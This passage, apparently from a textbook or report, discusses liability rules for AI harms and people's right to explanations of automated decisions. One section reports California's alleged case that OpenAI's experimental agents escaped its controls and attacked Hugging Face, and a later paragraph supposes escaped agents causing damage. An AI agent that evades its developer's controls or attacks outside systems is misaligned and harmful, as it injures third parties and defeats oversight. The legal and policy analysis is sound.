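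Opacity makes both parts of her case harder. In an ordinary program, an expert witness might find the faulty line of code and say that a competent engineer would have caught it. A neural network has no such line. The developer can say it ran all the usual tests, and nobody may be able to tell whether another test would have revealed the fault. The patient was already seriously ill and a doctor approved the dose, so the developer can also blame her illness or the doctor.

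Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for harm its product caused, however careful it was, so the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. This gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that a court would not have thought to require, and to sell less of a product that stays dangerous despite them.

The main argument against strict liability is that it can penalise a safer technology. Suppose doctors who read scans injure 100 patients a year, 20 of them through carelessness. A machine that injured 50 would be safer, but under pure strict liability its maker would have to compensate all 50, while the doctors have to compensate only 20. Product liability law reduces this problem by requiring the victim to show that the product was defective, but that brings back some of the difficulty of proof.

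Neither rule helps a victim if the company has no money. *Compulsory insurance*, which most countries have for drivers, solves this. The insurer also helps oversee the company, as insurers do with surgeons. But insurers have much less data for pricing AI risks than for pricing car accidents, where they can draw on millions of past cases, and the model they insured may change within weeks. A fault in a popular model could also injure thousands of people at once and bankrupt the insurer, whereas car accidents mostly happen one at a time.

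### How Europe's new rules deal with opacity

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) revises Europe's strict liability for defective products, and it explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If the overdosed patient sued under it, the case could go as follows:

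1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that is easy to understand, while protecting its trade secrets.
2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the developer complies but the case is still too complex for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The court presumes the rest.
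4. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

The directive's introductory recitals, in a text published by the Council of the European Union, say that a claimant need not explain the AI system's characteristics to show that her case is excessively difficult to prove. They also say that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

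A legal presumption against the developer is an unusual answer to opacity, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. But a developer that can't explain its system may struggle to rebut the presumption. A developer that kept good records and invested in interpretability would have a better defence.

Another provision favours developers, who escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time, or while the product remained under their control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Not having looked is no excuse if someone could have found it. But no existing method reliably finds every hidden fault in a large neural network, so some developers will surely argue that theirs was undiscoverable. If courts often accept this argument, opacity will protect developers after all. Countries are allowed to drop the defence, and Lanphear, Speier and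 Vandenberghe (2026), writing for lawyers who defend companies, report that Finland will continue to exclude it.

By September 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law, although the deadline is 9 December. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. A person generally has no claim against a private company under a directive until her country has adopted it, so at first a victim's rights may depend on where she lives.

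The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A woman refused a loan because of a fault in a bank's model gets nothing under it and would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same gap for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even when it is not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, makes customers bear its agent's losses.

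The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to sue for a wider range of harms, but withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament have since split over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Is anyone to blame for what a learning machine does?

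These rules determine who pays, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that perhaps nobody deserves the blame. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to predict its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience can act on rules that nobody gave it and that its makers couldn't have foreseen. Holding the makers responsible would then be unjust, and the machine can't be responsible either. Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and thought societies would have to either live with it or give up such machines.

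The most common reply is that people don't have to predict a particular accident to be responsible for risking it. A man who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, if any, but he is to blame if it bites one. A company that releases a model it can't predict has made a similar choice. In 2021 the philosopher Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology.

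This reply works well when the general kind of harm was foreseeable. It is weaker when a model fails in a way that nobody had imagined, or when responsibility is divided among many parties. The network's developer, the firm that supplied its training data, the hospital that bought it and the doctor who approved the dose may each have made a small, forgivable mistake. The law can deal with this more easily than moral philosophy can. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the European directive lets the victim claim all her compensation from any one of them, though she may never learn whom to blame. The companies then settle their shares among themselves.

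### California's case against OpenAI

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most cases rely on state law. The state attorneys general who have sued OpenAI are trying several legal theories. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June 2026 suit that alleges negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Personal liability could be a stronger deterrent than a fine on the company, which shareholders would mostly bear.

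On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. No court has ruled on these claims. The state says it bases them on "information and belief", a legal phrase for allegations it expects to support with evidence later. The table lists the state's main claims alongside OpenAI's public statements, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) and Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

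| California alleges that... | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|
| hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | It acknowledges that experimental models got past its controls and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems |
| the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight | It says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified |
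| OpenAI misled the public about safety, and disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents | It says it has been transparent, and has published technical and independent reports |
| OpenAI stonewalled the state's investigation | It says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office |

The two sides agree that the attack happened but disagree about whether OpenAI is at fault. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has in effect rejected the idea of a responsibility gap. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." His case depends on foreseeability, much like the case against the owner of the loose dog. OpenAI's answer that other laboratories face the same problem may not help it much, because OpenAI could have foreseen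 a danger that the whole industry has identified.

The state can make this case without explaining why the agents attacked. It needs to show what OpenAI knew, how it monitored its tests and what it told the public, and the evidence is in messages, logs and policies. A court can therefore hold a company to account for an opaque model if it can see the company's records, which is why the dispute over the subpoenas matters. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered them mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, the state will have to get the evidence through the court.

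The fines might be too small to deter anyone. Xinhua reports that California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each proven violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. To reach the $200 million in the earlier example, it would have to find 40,000 violations by each. Such a high count is conceivable because California courts can count each misleading statement separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated mostly by counting individual pieces of marketing for its pelvic mesh implants.

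California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and asks the court to order the company to change its practices. That order may matter most, because a company can decide that a violation was worth the fine, but if it defies a court order, it risks further penalties until it obeys.

### Harms that money cannot repair

Compensation works best for harms like a dented car, where money can put the victim roughly where she was before. It can't do this for someone who has died or whose medical records are all over the internet. It also doesn't help people who never find out that AI harmed them.

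Liability also can't fully deter very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs an experiment with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the danger. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $5 billion on safety, even if it is certain to be caught and held liable for all the damage.

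Governments have faced this problem with nuclear power. American reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. The law caps operators' liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. The public therefore carries the risk of the worst accidents, and depends on inspectors who can shut a reactor down before one happens. The European directive similarly allows, but doesn't require, countries to set up funds to compensate victims when the liable company has gone bankrupt.

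The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts deal with uninsurable risks by punishing near misses. If an escaped AI agent does $1 million of damage but could easily have done much worse, the court would add the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen to the damages. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, that would be $100 million. This would make a company pay for the risks it takes before they lead to a disaster it can't afford.

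This is a clever way to apply liability before a catastrophe, and it might suit incidents like the Hugging Face attack. But the judge would need an estimate of how likely the disaster had been, and experts disagree about such figures by factors of a hundred or more. This approach also works only if smaller accidents come first. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, somebody needs the power to stop the system before it fails, as California did with Waymo's cars on the freeway, and enough information to know when to use that power.

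## Are people owed reasons for decisions about them, however well the system is overseen?

Suppose oversight of a bank's lending model works as well as anyone could hope. Independent auditors have found the model accurate and fair to every group they checked, and a regulator will punish any lapse. A woman whom the model turns down can still ask why. The bank can show her the audit and tell her that the model is right about 95% of borrowers. That is good evidence that it was right about her, but she still won't know whether the bank had her facts right or what she could do to get a loan next year. Some philosophers think the bank owes her those answers too.

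### Planning, objecting and having a say

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the state arrests Josef K. and executes him a year later without telling him the charge. K. could not have followed rules he didn't know, and he can't dispute an accusation nobody has stated. Defendants would still have these complaints even if such a court convicted only guilty people.

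She argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which consists of three abilities. A loan applicant would use them as follows:

- *Agency* is the ability to plan. If she knows that the bank refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, she can pay some off before she reapplies.
- *Accountability* is the ability to make the bank answer for mistakes, such as recording a debt she doesn't have.
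- *Representation* is the ability to influence the rules. She might argue that student debt shouldn't count.

Vredenburgh thinks this interest is strong enough to support a right where an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it, as many banks, employers and courts do.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue against relying on audits, which might seem a less expensive way to protect the same interest. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal regulator. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and evidence of unfairness is little use to someone who can't recognise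 it. A jobseeker who learns that her credit score counted against her may not know that employers treat it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. If the employer had to state that reason, she could dispute it.

Behm's case supports giving people free lawyers at least as well as it supports giving them explanations, since his father, a lawyer, complained even though Behm never got an explanation. Vredenburgh wants people to have both explanations and free experts who can interpret them and argue on people's behalf, much as caseworkers do for people on welfare.

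She has fairly modest explanations in mind. An institution would state its main rules and the reasons for them, and tell people what generally helps to satisfy them. It would not have to trace how it reached each decision. One of her examples is an Australian government program that looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It took each person's income for the year and assumed they had earned it evenly. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no work and were right to claim. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own case.

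That program was simple enough to describe in a sentence. A short description of a neural network may be false, and Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. She hopes that simpler stand-in models can supply the rules, although a stand-in can match a network's decisions 90% of the time and still be wrong about the reasons for them. If a decision imposes a serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she would forbid models that leave people unable to understand how to meet the rules. She is more lenient about decisions that distribute benefits, such as a single employer's choice of whom to hire. She counts credit as an entitlement, so on her view a bank might have to give up an accurate, well-audited network if nobody could explain its rules.

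Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases. According to a summary by MINT Research, they accept that explanations are sometimes useful, but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh concedes some of this. She says an explanation achieves nothing without an appeals process, and that it is sometimes better to make each decision matter less. If banks used a variety of scoring models, a refusal under one would do less damage, and the applicant would have less need for a detailed explanation. This approach wouldn't help a prisoner, who can't apply to a different parole board.

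### Reasons that everyone could accept

Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that a parole board can't justify keeping someone in prison just by showing that its psychiatrist predicts reoffending very reliably. The prisoner and his family would want to know how he could still be dangerous.

The philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason helps explain why people are owed reasons for decisions about them. He held that when people exercise political power over fellow citizens, they should justify it with reasons that citizens of different beliefs could all accept. Some philosophers conclude that any organisation that automates decisions about people's rights, wellbeing or opportunities should have a legal duty to show that it can explain and justify them. They reject the objection that human minds are opaque too, on the grounds that it compares a neural network with a single brain and ignores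 the institutions in which people reason. For example, a judge has to publish her reasons, and an appeal court can reject them. They add that such institutions may be a more trustworthy answer to opacity than software that explains models.

Other philosophers respond that opaque AI can meet the standard of public reason in medicine if public bodies check that it is accurate and safe. This seems plausible, because nearly everyone wants a correct diagnosis and so can accept accuracy as a reason. People disagree much more about what should count in parole decisions. Suppose a model accurately predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, based partly on the neighbourhood where he grew up. He can accept the statistics and still object that a board shouldn't hold his childhood address against him. But he can't raise that objection unless somebody tells him that the address counted.

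### How the model got there, and whether it was right

Explaining a decision does not necessarily justify it. *Justifiability and AI* borrows a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Explaining how a model calculated its output gives something like motivating reasons, while justifying the decision requires normative ones.

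Muralidharan and Savulescu argue for justification over transparency by imagining Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy could give him a few more years, but it would take away his appetite and blister his mouth, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy food with his community. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy. An AI recommends palliative care, which is better for him, but partly because of his ethnic group, which happens to be correlated with preferences and side effects like his. If Dave learned only how the AI reached its recommendation, he might reject it as racist and choose the wrong treatment. An explanation of why the recommendation was right would also show his doctor what she had overlooked.

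They propose using two models. The first makes a recommendation by whatever route it likes. The second composes an argument that the recommendation is correct, and need not describe what the first one did. They claim that this serves the usual purposes of transparency at least as well as transparency does:

- *Fairness.* Auditors can check whether a bank gives consistent reasons to similar applicants.
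- *Planning.* People can try to meet reasonable standards, whereas they may be unable to do anything about a model's quirks, such as a penalty for their race.
- *Challenge.* People should challenge decisions that are wrong, and how a model reached a decision doesn't settle whether it is wrong.
- *Trust.* It is hard to defend a wrong decision without a false claim or a bad inference, which an expert may notice.

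Their claim about trust needs better evidence. They admit that a plausible but unsound argument may persuade people, and the car buyers who saw an AI's reasons were no better at rejecting its wrong advice. The claim may hold for experts with time to check.

Their claim about challenging decisions is hard to reconcile with cases of discrimination. Under American law, a lender that rejects someone because of her race has wronged her, even if she would probably have defaulted. So she has reason to care why she was rejected, as well as whether the decision was correct. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that past injustice affects people's ability to repay, so even a procedurally fair model will use race or something correlated with it. They may be right about the statistics, but a law against using race exists partly to stop lenders from acting on them.

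Researchers who study why the public accepts official decisions take the related view that officials should give reasons and say who is responsible, but should not open the whole process to the public. They recall a British comedy sketch in which an official types in a claimant's details and announces, "Computer says no." Showing him the algorithm would only make the scene more absurd. They argue that people under observation are less willing to change their minds or ask basic questions, and that too much technical detail would obscure what the public needs to know. But they are studying what makes decisions *seem* legitimate, and a false reason might do that as well as a true one.

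### Can a justification be honest if nobody knows what drove the output?

Whether a bank's explanation for refusing an applicant is honest depends on what it claims. "We refused you because your debts are too high" is a claim about the cause of the refusal, and the bank has no grounds for it if nobody knows what drove the network's score. The bank could honestly say, "Your debts are high enough to justify a refusal, but we don't know whether they caused this one." The applicant would surely then ask what did cause it.

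The bank could make the first statement true by acting on it. As Peters argued, people who give a reason tend to feel bound by it afterwards. Muralidharan and Savulescu rely on a similar idea when they imagine a banker who refuses applicants with a credit score below 700, while her software has a hidden threshold of 710 for Indian applicants. If the software rejected an Indian applicant with a score of 705, she would notice that this broke the stated rule and approve the loan. They conclude that the bank's procedure is fair even though the software isn't. But if the banker has to check every case against the rule, she has little need for the software.

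A network is most useful to a bank when it distinguishes between applicants whom the stated rules treat alike, and in these cases justifications reveal least. Suppose 1,000 applicants all have debts high enough to justify a refusal. Using the network, the bank refuses 300 of the 500 in the north of the city and 100 of the 500 in the south. It can give all 400 a sound reason, which is their debt, but none of them learns that 600 people with similar debts got loans.

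Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss a similar case, in which a racist model rejects Sam, a black man with a credit score of 680. The bank tells him that his score is below 720, but it usually rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. They propose regular audits that compare the reasons given to different applicants. Such audits could expose the bias, but Sam can't make that comparison himself, so the value of the justification he receives depends on oversight.

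### Three answers to one refusal

Suppose a woman who earns £28,000 applies to borrow £10,000. The bank's out-of-date records show that she owes £9,000, but she has just paid off a £4,000 credit card. The network gives her a score of 0.58, and the bank lends only to people who score at least 0.60. The bank could respond in three ways.

*The bank could show her the model's internals.* It would give her the network's weights and the data the model used about her. An expert could use these to confirm that the bank hadn't made up the score, but they wouldn't tell her why it was low. She might notice the wrong debt figure, but she wouldn't need the weights for that.

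*It could tell her what would have changed the result.* The bank reruns her application with one detail changed at a time. It finds that the network would have approved her with debts of £6,000 or less, or with an income of £33,000 or more. She asks what debts the bank has on file, gets the figure corrected to £5,000 and receives the loan. Nobody has to understand the network, and a supervisor could check the bank's statement by repeating the test. However, the bank chooses which changes to report. If an address in the south would also have got her the loan, the bank has a motive to leave that out. The statement also doesn't show that the bank is right to weigh debts as it does.

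*It could offer a human review with reasons.* A loan officer who hasn't seen the score reads her file, hears about the credit card and makes a fresh decision. If he refuses her, he writes down why. His reasons are at least meant to be the ones he acted on, and he can consider things that aren't among the network's inputs, such as a job offer. But reviews are slow and expensive, and he may have prejudices of his own. If he sees the network's score first, he may defer to it.

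The statement of what would have changed the result is probably the best value for most applicants, since it costs little to produce and lets them correct errors and plan. Human review also lets applicants contest the decision, because someone with the power to change it has to listen to them. A bank could send the statement to everyone it refuses and offer the review to anyone who appeals.

### What European law requires

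People in the European Union already have some legal right to reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. When the regulation allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, that person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

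The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused CK, an Austrian customer, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. Yet the information it gave her indicated that her credit was very good, and the Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong.

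In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data:

- She must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used.
- Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The firm can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complex.
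- A national court may decide that it is enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
- If the real profile differed from the one the firm described to her, it has to explain the difference.

A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret.

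The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a justification that someone writes without considering how the system reached its result. Muralidharan and Savulescu would prefer the law to require justifications instead of transparency. But the ruling may still allow opaque networks, because a bank can run tests to find out what would have changed a result.

CK may still be unable to check what the firm tells her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to give her its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could verify its account. The CJEU did not require this. If the firm claims secrecy, the authority or court sees the sensitive material, so her individual right depends partly on trusting that institution to compare the material with the firm's explanation.

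A lender can't avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions merely by buying its scores from another company. Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that, under an earlier ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rules may not apply if a loan officer uses the score as only one consideration among several.

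Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover more of these cases. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a human makes the final choice. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including lending and hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation, such as a bank, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

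Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027, because the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify lending and hiring systems as high-risk apply only from that date. Article 86 is not in the chapter that the Digital Omnibus postponed, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. Until December 2027, an applicant may have a stronger right to an explanation if software alone refused her than if a loan officer did so after glancing at its score.
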